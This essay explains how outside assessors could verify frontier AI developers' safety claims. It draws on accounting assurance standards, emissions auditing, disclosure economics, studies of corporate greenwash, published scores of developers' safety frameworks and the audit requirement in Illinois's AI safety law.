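# Third-party verification of AI developers' safety claims when the evidence is about process

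## What is being verified, and what is missing

In third-party verification of AI safety claims, a body outside the company checks what an AI developer says about the safety of its models. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models publish their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, test results, and reports in which they argue that the remaining risk is small, but most of the supporting evidence stays inside the company. The people who try to check these claims have borrowed much of their vocabulary from accounting, where "assurance" means roughly that an independent expert examines someone's statement and tells others how far they can rely on it.

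Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that third-party verification would still be needed even if companies published more. Some details, such as how a company models a chemical or biological attack, could help attackers, and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Readers of a public report can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The company also has a motive to judge its own precautions leniently because it is competing to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

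### The parties and the parts

Accountants already have general rules for checking statements that are not financial accounts. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, says every engagement has at least three parties. A "responsible party" answers for what is being checked, a "practitioner" checks it, and "intended users" rely on the result. For AI, these are the developer, the assessor, and the customers, insurers, investors and officials who use the assessment. The developer may be one of the intended users but not the only one, and the assessor can be neither the developer nor an intended user. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, adds that the responsible party has to acknowledge its responsibilities, so that it and the practitioner have the right relationship and both understand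 who answers for what.

The work consists of a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The assessor judges the claim against the criteria. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One firm might measure it by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months, and the two measures would give different results for the same customers. The board therefore wants criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If a developer states only that it "tests its models responsibly", an assessor cannot verify the claim, however much access the developer gives.

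Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In an "attestation" engagement, the company measures itself and the practitioner checks the company's statement. In a "direct" engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. An outside laboratory that runs its own tests on a model is doing something close to a direct engagement, while an assessor who checks whether a developer's records support its risk report is doing attestation.

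### Cash, emissions and a release decision

Suppose a company reports $40 million in the bank. Under *AS 2310*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, the auditor chooses which accounts to check, then contacts the bank and receives its reply directly, so the company has little chance to intercept or alter it. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to resend it directly, and if it never does, the request counts as unanswered. The auditor may instead look up the balance in the bank's own system. Both methods provide asset evidence, which shows that a thing exists and how much of it there is. The evidence is strong because the bank knows the balance, keeps its own record and counts in the same dollars.

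Sulphur dioxide from a power station is harder to verify because nobody can count it afterwards. In the US acid rain programme, one tradable allowance permits a utility to emit one ton, and regulators check the instruments that measure emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* (2025) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if each plant determines its actual emissions accurately, which is why the law requires plants to measure continuously.

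A meter can be wrong, so EPA's *Procedure 1. Quality Assurance Requirements for Gas Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems* (2016) requires regular checks of monitors used to show compliance with emission standards. Every day the operator checks for drift at two concentrations. Every quarter the operator audits the monitor. In one version of the audit, the operator feeds it gas of a certified concentration, three times at each of two levels, through the same filters as the chimney gas. The average reading must be within 15% of the certified value or within 5 parts per million, whichever is greater. With a cylinder certified at 200 parts per million, an average of 220 passes and 240 fails. Normally at least once in four quarters, the operator must also compare the monitor with a separate reference method. A monitor that fails is "out of control", and the plant cannot use its readings to show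 compliance until it passes again.

The plant can do much of this itself because someone else has certified what is in the cylinder. The EU's emissions trading system adds an outside verifier. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), the verifier normally visits the site, looks at how the measuring devices work and interviews people, then gives an opinion on whether the reported total is free of material error. All of this is outcome evidence, an observation of the result itself. Counts of injuries and of harmful AI incidents are also outcome evidence.

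Now take the claim that a developer properly assessed a model before releasing it. The assessor will find a test report, a sign-off in a ticketing system, the minutes of a meeting, and a few people who remember the meeting. This is process evidence, meaning records and testimony that show what an organisation did. A decision leaves no physical stock to count, and "properly assessed" has no unit of measurement. One developer can use the phrase after a week of automated tests and another after three months of expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the difference. Nobody issues an equivalent of the certified cylinder either, which would be a reference model of known danger that an assessor could run through the developer's tests to check whether they give accurate results.

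There is also usually no outside party who could confirm the claim. Brundage and colleagues describe an exception, in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran tests before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. An assessor could write to such a body, much as an auditor writes to a bank, and ask what it tested and when. But the body cannot confirm how the developer's staff interpreted the results, or what else they knew when they decided.

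Financial auditors also sometimes have nobody suitable to ask. The PCAOB then suggests other evidence, such as later payments from the customer, shipping documents or signed contracts. These can usually be traced to someone outside the company, whereas the minutes of a developer's release meeting can be traced only to its own staff. The assessor therefore has to look for the most reliable internal evidence, and the IAASB offers some rules of thumb, all with exceptions. Observing a control (a step in an organisation's procedures meant to prevent or catch a failure) is more reliable than asking about it, and a record written at the time is more reliable than a later recollection. Internal records are also more reliable when the controls over them are effective, though this rule is a little circular if those controls are what is in doubt.

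Assurance over processes is routine. The IAASB's examples of what practitioners examine include the effectiveness of a firm's procedures for hiring and training staff. In a financial audit, however, an assessor who has examined the controls over cash can also check the cash itself. Auditors call this kind of direct check a substantive test. For much of what AI developers claim about safety, the substantive test is weak or absent, so the conclusion has to rest almost entirely on the controls.

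### Evaluating a model, verifying a claim, auditing an organisation

Much of the outside work on AI is loosely called "evaluation" or "audit". Brundage and colleagues distinguish these terms. An evaluation measures or characterises something, as when testers give a model a set of hacking tasks and score it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that those tests took place before the release date, or that a stated figure for computing power is right. They use "assessment" to mean either or both. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance about them.

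A laboratory can evaluate a model well without verifying any statement in the developer's report, and an assessor can confirm that the developer ran a certain test even if the test is worthless. In this area, Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call abstraction error, where someone examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Tests on a public model reveal little about a more capable one that the company uses only internally, about whether thieves could copy it, or about who can overrule the safety team.

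The terms "audit" and "assurance" do not yet have settled meanings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for an examination of outcomes, mostly after deployment and aimed at finding fault, and "assurance" for work that covers both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. They interview the people who build and use a system and also examine data, models and experimental results, because they consider each an incomplete signal. They acknowledge that they do not try to show that good process causes good outcomes, and that they rely on the widely accepted premise that process shapes outcomes. That seems reasonable for the two systems they tested, a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, where there are also results to examine. An assessment has to rely on the premise far more when the outcome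 in question is a catastrophe that has not happened.

### How sure, and sure of what

An assessor can give two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the assessor states a positive conclusion, that in their opinion the company complied with the rule in all material respects. Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence, and the assessor says only that, in the IAASB's model wording, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company failed to comply. The second statement is weaker because the assessor looked less hard and so had fewer chances to find a problem, but a casual reader may well take the two as equivalent.

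The IAASB puts no percentage on either limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can range from just above what would be "clearly more than inconsequential" to readers up to just below reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

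The IAASB does not allow limited assurance as a fallback for hard claims. A subject or set of criteria that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, and a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance partway through for that reason.

A second distinction is between a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether they did follow it over a period. For example, a rule that sends every serious alert to one manager with no deputy is badly designed, because alerts will sit unread whenever the manager is on holiday, even if everyone follows the rule. Adding a deputy may make the design sound, but if engineers close alerts themselves on busy days, the control does not operate effectively. In the amendments that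 accompany its standard, the IAASB asks that controls be applied consistently throughout the stated period by people with the competence and authority to do the job. A developer's published rules are at best evidence of design, and the IAASB also warns that an opinion on design alone gives no assurance that the control achieved its purpose.

### An invented developer and its three statements

An example will make the rest easier to follow. Imagine a frontier AI developer; it is invented, and so are its numbers. It has a frontier AI framework, meaning published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. In one year it made 12 release decisions and logged 400 safety alerts that its rules say staff must escalate. At the end of the year it makes three statements:

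1. It assessed every model before release and escalated every alert.
2. Its evidence supports its risk assessment.
3. The remaining risk is very low.

The first statement looks most like accounting. It concerns the past, the framework supplies criteria, and there are at least records to count. An assessor can review each of the 12 decisions. The word "every" means that 399 escalations out of 400 would make the statement false as written. Whether one lapse matters depends on materiality, the accountants' term for whether an error could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions.

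A more serious problem is that both totals come from the developer. An alert that an engineer dismissed without logging is not among the 400, and a model that staff used internally without calling it a release may not be among the 12. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that the company has left out nothing material. Companies can hide bank accounts too, but a financial auditor can at least ask the bank what other dealings it has with the company.

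Statement 2 concerns an inference that no log entry can settle. If the developer ran every test in its framework and its model failed to give useful help with a biological weapon, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Two competent assessors could read the same file and disagree, which reliable criteria should prevent. The assessor can bring in a biologist and, under the IAASB's rules, may accept the biologist's findings as evidence, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Any doubts about statement 1 also apply to statement 2, because tests that staff skipped or ran after the release cannot have supported the decision.

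The truth of statement 3 depends on things outside the company's files: how attackers behave, how customers use the models, and whether the safeguards still work next year. The accounting rules give little help with such a claim. The IAASB notes that a conclusion about a process is ordinarily limited to the period the assessor examined, with no opinion on whether the process will keep working. Its table of possible subjects has a blank entry for the future operation of a system or process, and the board explains that it leaves entries blank where practitioners are unlikely to take on such work. The board does list some forecasts, such as the amount of greenhouse gases that newly planted trees will capture, but that amount has a unit, unlike "very low".

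A numerical risk estimate would be of limited help. Suppose this hypothetical developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a hypothetical rival has a 1 in 100 chance. The developer would get through the year without a catastrophe 99.99% of the time and the rival 99% of the time, so a year without one at either company is hardly any evidence about which is safer.

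## How much a developer's own report is worth before anyone checks it

Most readers, such as a customer deciding whether to buy or an official deciding whether to be concerned, have only the developer's own report, and the developer chose what to include in it. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, usually with the example of a salesman and a buyer. In their analysis, how much the salesman's claims are worth depends mostly on whether the buyer can catch him in a false statement.

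### When silence is bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. He can also be vague, as long as what he says is true. In the same year, Grossman analysed sellers who know more than their customers in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and reached much the same conclusion.

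Suppose product quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If no seller discloses anything, buyers expect the average, 50. Sellers above 50 lose by this, so they all disclose. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and the average falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst seller is silent. Milgrom's buyers skip these rounds by starting from "extreme skepticism". They assume that a seller withholds only what is very unfavourable, so the seller's best reply is to tell them everything.

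The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a developer reports that a model scored "below our 50% threshold" on a hacking test, a reader of this kind assumes the score was 49%, because a developer with a score of 12% would have published that number.

If AI developers and their readers behaved like this, outside assessors would only have to check that published statements were true, because readers' suspicion would push developers to disclose the rest. But Milgrom's result requires that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding something, and that the seller's statements can be checked. Much of what developers publish about safety does not meet the last condition.

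### When nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides the theory into two branches. In "verifiable disclosure", which Grossman and Milgrom started, people can withhold information but not lie. In "cheap talk", they can say anything at no direct cost. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' interests are.

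Precise claims stop being informative when a developer wants to seem safer than it is. Suppose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100, readers want an accurate estimate, and the developer wants them to estimate 10 points too high. A developer at 60 would claim 70, readers would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then claim 80, and soon the figure would mean nothing. Two rough labels can still be informative, though. Suppose developers below 30 call themselves "weak" and the others "strong", so that readers estimate 15 for the first label and 65 for the second. A developer at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one label. Any developer below 30 does better with "weak", and any above 30 does better with "strong". With a 10-point bias, no finer division works, and with a 25-point bias, even two labels carry no information.

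*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, describes the two extremes. A sender can reveal everything when the receiver wants the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from what the sender says.

A frontier developer is somewhere between these. It doesn't want a catastrophe either, so its report is worth something, but it also wants to release before its competitors do. Under the model, its report should be most credible when it goes against its commercial interest. "This model needs stronger safeguards than the last one" is credible because safeguards are a burden. A careful developer and a careless one would both write "We assessed this model properly", so a reader learns almost nothing from that statement without a check. Penalties for false statements can make cheap talk more like verifiable disclosure, but only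 where a court could establish that the statement was false.

### Two innocent reasons for silence

Even when statements are verifiable, unravelling can stop before firms disclose everything. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) points to two known reasons: disclosure may be costly (Verrecchia, 1983), or outsiders may not know whether the firm has the information (Dye, 1985).

If quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 100 but disclosing costs each seller *c*, sellers below some threshold *t* stay silent, and buyers expect quality of *t*/2 from a silent seller. A seller at the threshold must do equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With *c* = 10, the threshold is 20. A seller there nets 20 − 10 = 10 by disclosing and also gets 10 by staying silent, because the silent sellers average 10. If the cost reaches 50, the threshold reaches 100, so nobody discloses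 and buyers learn nothing from silence.

For an AI developer, the drawbacks of publishing include the information it reveals to rivals and attackers. They may also include an assessor's fee, if nobody believes the developer's statement without an assessor's signature. The same calculation applies to the fee, and it implies that the developers with the weakest safety work won't buy outside assessment when it is voluntary.

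Now drop the cost and suppose that only half of the sellers know their own quality. A silent seller may be hiding something or may simply not know. Out of 100 sellers, 50 know nothing and average 50. Of the other 50, those below the threshold *t* stay silent; there are *t*/2 of them, and they average *t*/2. Buyers can't separate the two groups, so they value every silent seller at the average of both, and a seller at the threshold must be indifferent between that average and the truth:

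*t* = (50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (50 + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. Sellers who know they are at 30 keep quiet, and buyers take them for 41.

Replace "knows its quality" with "ran the test" and this describes a developer whose report has no result for, say, a biological weapons evaluation. The threshold depends heavily on how many developers readers believe ran it:

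| Developers that ran the test | Those that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 90% |

Even when nine developers in ten have run the test, the remaining tenth gives cover to nearly everyone in the bottom quarter.

In Dye's setting, chance decides who is informed, whereas a developer can choose whether to test. In the first row of the table, a developer that doesn't test gets 41. One that tests gets 41 if it hides the result and about 71 on average if it publishes, or about 59 overall. Testing is therefore worthwhile unless its drawbacks amount to more than about 17 points. If every developer reasoned like this, they would all test, readers would know that a silent developer was hiding a result, and silence would unravel again. The ambiguity can last only if something stops developers from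 testing. That could plausibly be expense, haste, or fear of creating a bad result that a court or regulator might one day find. This fear is probably greatest at the developers with most to worry about.

This gives an assessor a useful task that requires few resources. Suppose the invented developer, which made 12 releases in the year, publishes a biology result for nine of them. The three missing results are ambiguous on their own, but the developer also states that it assessed every model before release. If the biology test is part of that assessment and an assessor confirms that all 12 tests took place, the developer has three results it chose not to publish. Readers can then treat those results as probably bad, even though the assessor hasn't disclosed any scores. The developer could say it withheld them for security, but security is a much better reason to withhold the test questions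 than a simple pass or fail.

### What people and companies do with the option

All of this assumes that readers suspect the worst about whatever isn't disclosed. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, chose whether to disclose private information before the other, the receiver, acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the first steps of unravelling. The unravelling then stalled because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected to get away with more withheld more.

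Silence benefits some sellers even when readers are only slightly too trusting. If readers rate a silent seller at 25 when they should rate it at zero, every seller below 25 stays silent, and readers overrate that group by 12.5 points on average.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when participants didn't get repeated feedback. Their finding is therefore much less worrying for markets where buyers soon find out what they bought than for catastrophic risk, where someone who trusted a thin safety report may get no feedback for years.

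Companies have often reported selectively on environmental matters. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, so as to create an overly positive image. A company can do this without lying. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of progress but had installed them on only three of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed to Alaska, where the law was strictest.

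Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electric utilities' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts with emissions calculated from their fuel use. The utilities sent the reports to a registry that the US Department of Energy ran from the 1990s, but they were required to file detailed fuel-use data with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. As a group, the utilities that joined the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell at the utilities that stayed out. In an earlier version of the study, described in University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), 323 of the 550 reports, or 59%, came from companies whose emissions had gone up.

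The registry's rules allowed this. A company could report on single projects and leave out everything else, so a utility that saved two million tons at one plant and added five million across the rest could truthfully report a saving of two million. A company could also choose as its baseline any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. The department tightened the rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures.

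The study doesn't show that the joiners were dirtier companies. They tended to be large and, according to the university's account, they also faced growing demand, which would raise total emissions even at a well-run utility. Membership had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity. A voluntary report of a reduction carried very little information about whether total emissions had fallen, and finding that out required a second, compulsory set of records.

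Studies disagree on whether companies that disclose more also perform better. Lyon and Maxwell cite two earlier studies, one by Patten and one by Cho and Patten, in which firms with more toxic emissions relative to their sales disclosed more about the environment. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, returned to the question with 191 firms in the five most polluting US industries. They counted only voluntary disclosures and found that the cleaner firms disclosed more, as economic theory would predict. They also found patterns that the theory couldn't explain and that looked more like firms defending their legitimacy. According to a press release on the study, carried as Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, companies shamed into disclosure by bad press tend to offer "soft"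 information that is hard to verify. The amount a company discloses is therefore a poor guide to its performance, and a reader would do better to count the statements that someone could show to be false.

Lyon and Maxwell try to reconcile the conflicting findings by adding an activist to Dye's kind of model. In their version, a firm has two activities, each of which may help or harm the environment, and its manager learns each outcome only with some probability. The activist may audit the firm, and penalises it if it has disclosed a success while concealing a failure. Disclosure then rises with expected performance over some ranges and falls over others, so studies of different groups of firms could correctly find opposite trends.

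More pressure from the activist deters greenwash and leads firms with poor prospects to disclose more, but some firms with good prospects stop disclosing altogether. Presumably a firm with a good reputation gains little from publishing another success and risks an audit by doing so. Lyon and Maxwell mention that at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, but gave less attention to Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change. Similarly, a developer that publishes 200 pages on its safety work gives its critics more to quote than one that publishes five.

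Lyon and Maxwell also find that a good environmental management system (the internal procedures a firm uses to track its own impacts) makes greenwash less attractive to firms with poor prospects. This fits the table above, because the more certain outsiders are that a firm would have known about a problem, the less it is protected by the possibility that it didn't know. That is a reason to verify a developer's procedures even where nobody can verify the outcome.

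Scrutiny also seems to matter outside the models. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. Its measure of selective disclosure identifies companies that report many minor environmental indicators and leave out the consequential ones, as its researchers explain in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016). They conclude that scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global transparency norms are key influences on how far companies do this.

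### Scores for AI developers' documents

Nobody has checked AI developers' reports the way Kim and Lyon checked utilities' reports, because developers don't have to file anything equivalent to the fuel-use data. Outside groups have instead graded what developers publish.

The most detailed grading of safety commitments so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scores the frontier AI frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it meets in exemplary fashion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are relative to an ideal that Stelling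 and colleagues call aspirational. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

A more telling figure is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. The burden of disclosure probably doesn't explain this, because at least one competitor has already published each of those provisions and stayed in business. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well yet.

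Many of the low scores come from silence. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The excuses for silence are weak here, because a company knows whether it has a chief risk officer and saying so wouldn't help an attacker. A company might have one and not think to mention it, and detailed commitments can create legal liability, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Still, this is about as close to Milgrom's conditions as AI safety gets, and a reader who takes the silence as bad news is probably right more often than not.

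Vague language accounts for much of the rest. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. If a developer says only that it "may consider" a pause, no later event could show that it broke its commitment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. This resembles the utilities' free choice of baseline, but it also means that if all the competitors get worse together, none of them appears to have gotten worse.

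The scores depend on judgement. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, and discloses this. Other graders rank companies differently. Meta gets 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while the website AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because they score only written commitments, while others also count research and other publications. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

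*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* grades how much companies disclose about their models and business. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, when the index began. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the exact middle. The index suggests that these five share an incentive to avoid scoring badly but have little reason to stand out. This pattern doesn't fit unravelling, in which readers would punish every gap, so the most transparent of the five would keep disclosing more and the others would have to follow.

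Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers about their disclosures scored considerably higher in the index. A high score may therefore reflect diligent communication as much as careful development, and the index isn't designed to measure whether the models are safe.

Public documents can show what a company has promised and whether the promise is specific enough to hold it to. Sometimes they also show that the company broke a promise. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders can also compare versions of a document. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, released the month before,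 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Without a change log that gives reasons, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company had good reason to revise its framework or was backing away from its commitments.

Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks at face value, without checking whether companies follow them. They may therefore have underrated companies whose practices are better than their paperwork and overrated those whose practices are worse. They say that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was adequate, so a company could earn marks for capability thresholds set too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Their suggestion that closing the gap to the peer ceiling could substantially improve safety depends on their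 stated assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk.

An outsider could look up the dates of the invented developer's 12 releases and see whether the promised report came out with each one. But only the developer's staff can open the ticketing system that holds the 400 alerts.

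## Turning a safety claim into statements that can be tested

An assessor with a login to that ticketing system still needs to know what to look for. The invented developer's first statement, that it assessed every model before release and escalated every alert, combines two procedures and does not define an assessment, a release or an escalation. The assessor therefore rewrites it as narrower statements before collecting evidence. Each one needs a subject, a period, a criterion, and a description of the evidence that would refute it.

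Writing down the refuting evidence is the most useful part, because it exposes statements that no amount of access could settle. Suppose the invented developer's framework requires a signed assessment before each release, a fixed list of tests, a full account of the results in the risk report, and escalation of alerts within 24 hours. The assessor's list might then look like this:

| Statement | Subject | Period | Criterion | Evidence that would refute it |
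|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety lead signed an assessment before each release | 12 releases | January to December | Sign-off comes before release | A signature dated after the release, or a thirteenth release |
| Staff ran every listed test on the version they released | The same 12 releases | January to December | The framework's list of tests | A missing test, or results from an earlier version |
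| Staff passed every alert to the duty manager in time | 400 logged alerts | January to December | The 24-hour limit | A late or unescalated alert, or one that never reached the log |
| The risk report gives all required results accurately | The year's risk report | January to December | The framework's reporting rule | A figure that differs from the test record, or an omitted result |
| The remaining risk is very low | All models | Not stated | None | Nothing the assessor can specify |

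The 400 alerts come from the developer's log, so the assessor needs a second source, such as the monitoring system's raw output, to find any alerts that staff didn't log.

The statement about the risk report covers only part of the developer's claim that its evidence supports its risk assessment. An assessor can check the published figures against the test records, but the report's argument can be bad even if its figures are accurate.

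"Very low" has no time period or criterion. The developer could replace it with a statement that no released model reached the framework's danger threshold in the required tests, which an assessor could check. This claim is much weaker because a model can pass the tests and still be dangerous. The assessor should insist that the developer publish the weaker claim, not the original, next to the assessor's name.

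### Is the framework a suitable yardstick?

Most of the criteria in the table come from the developer's own framework. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be reliable, so that different practitioners reach consistent results, and also relevant, complete, neutral and understandable. Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the intended users decide, complete if they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions, neutral if they are free from bias, and understandable if the users can understand the resulting information. The IAASB presumes that criteria meet these requirements if they come from a law, or from a recognised body that followed a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. It makes no such presumption about a framework that a company wrote for itself, so the assessor has to check those criteria against each requirement.

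Reliability is the easiest to examine. Suppose the framework required staff to escalate alerts "promptly", with no time limit, and that staff escalated 310 of the 400 alerts within an hour and 366 within a day. From the same records, an assessor would report 90 lapses if they took "promptly" to mean an hour, but 34 if they took it to mean a day. A 24-hour limit removes the disagreement and makes the claim about "every alert" false. Where a framework is vague, the assessor can sometimes make it testable by agreeing on a written interpretation with the developer before seeing the data, and publishing it with the conclusion. If the developer refuses, the IAASB's rules would normally require the assessor to decline the work.

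A precise rule may still be irrelevant. Two assessors will agree on whether a model scored below 50% on a multiple-choice biology exam, but an official wants to know whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A developer that mainly wants a clean audit has some reason to prefer rules like the exam threshold.

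An assessor can check a framework for completeness against the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must address. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responses to incidents, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. A framework limited to public releases would be incomplete. But the list only covers topics, so a developer can address all ten without committing to much on any of them.

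A framework that a company wrote for itself is weakest on neutrality. A developer that already knows its model scored 48% can set the danger threshold at 50%. The finished document wouldn't reveal this, but the dates might, so the assessor should check whether the developer set the threshold before or after seeing the first result.

Some ordinary words also have special meanings. In the Illinois Act, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A developer using this definition can truthfully say it assessed every model before deployment, even if its staff had used one for months before the assessment. The Act covers extensive internal use separately, but a customer who reads only the claim wouldn't know to ask about that use.

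### A yardstick that the developer can change

If an assessor judges a developer against the developer's own framework, the developer ought to pass, because it wrote the criteria and can change them during the assessment. The counterargument is that the framework is public and specific, and that the developer must publish a reason for any change.

Publishing a framework does help, because the company can't then quietly judge itself by a looser one, and outsiders can compare the published framework with those of rival companies, as Stelling and colleagues did.

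The claim that frameworks are specific is much weaker, because many of them rely on phrases like "may consider". The Illinois Act doesn't forbid such phrases. It requires a developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten matters, but sets no minimum for most of them. The penalties may encourage vagueness, because a large developer faces a fine if it fails to comply with its own framework, and a promise of "timely" escalation is much harder to break than a promise to escalate within 24 hours. California has a similar law, and the level of detail it requires is still undecided, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

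Illinois requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. On a plain reading, the developer could also loosen a threshold, release a model under it, and publish the new threshold up to 30 days after changing it.

Amending a rule can make a developer appear to improve while its staff get much slower. Suppose four of the 34 late alerts came in the first half of the year and 30 in the second, and only one of those 30 took longer than 72 hours. On 1 July the developer extends its limit from 24 hours to 72, citing the growing number of alerts. An assessor who applies the rule in force on each day finds four lapses in the first half and one in the second. The developer's reason may still be a good one, so the assessor should report the count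 under both rules, with the date of the change, and let readers judge.

With that kind of care, the framework is a reasonable standard for judging whether the developer kept its commitments. Judging whether those commitments were sufficient requires criteria that the developer didn't write.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the duties begin in 2028.

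The audit is one of these, and it applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

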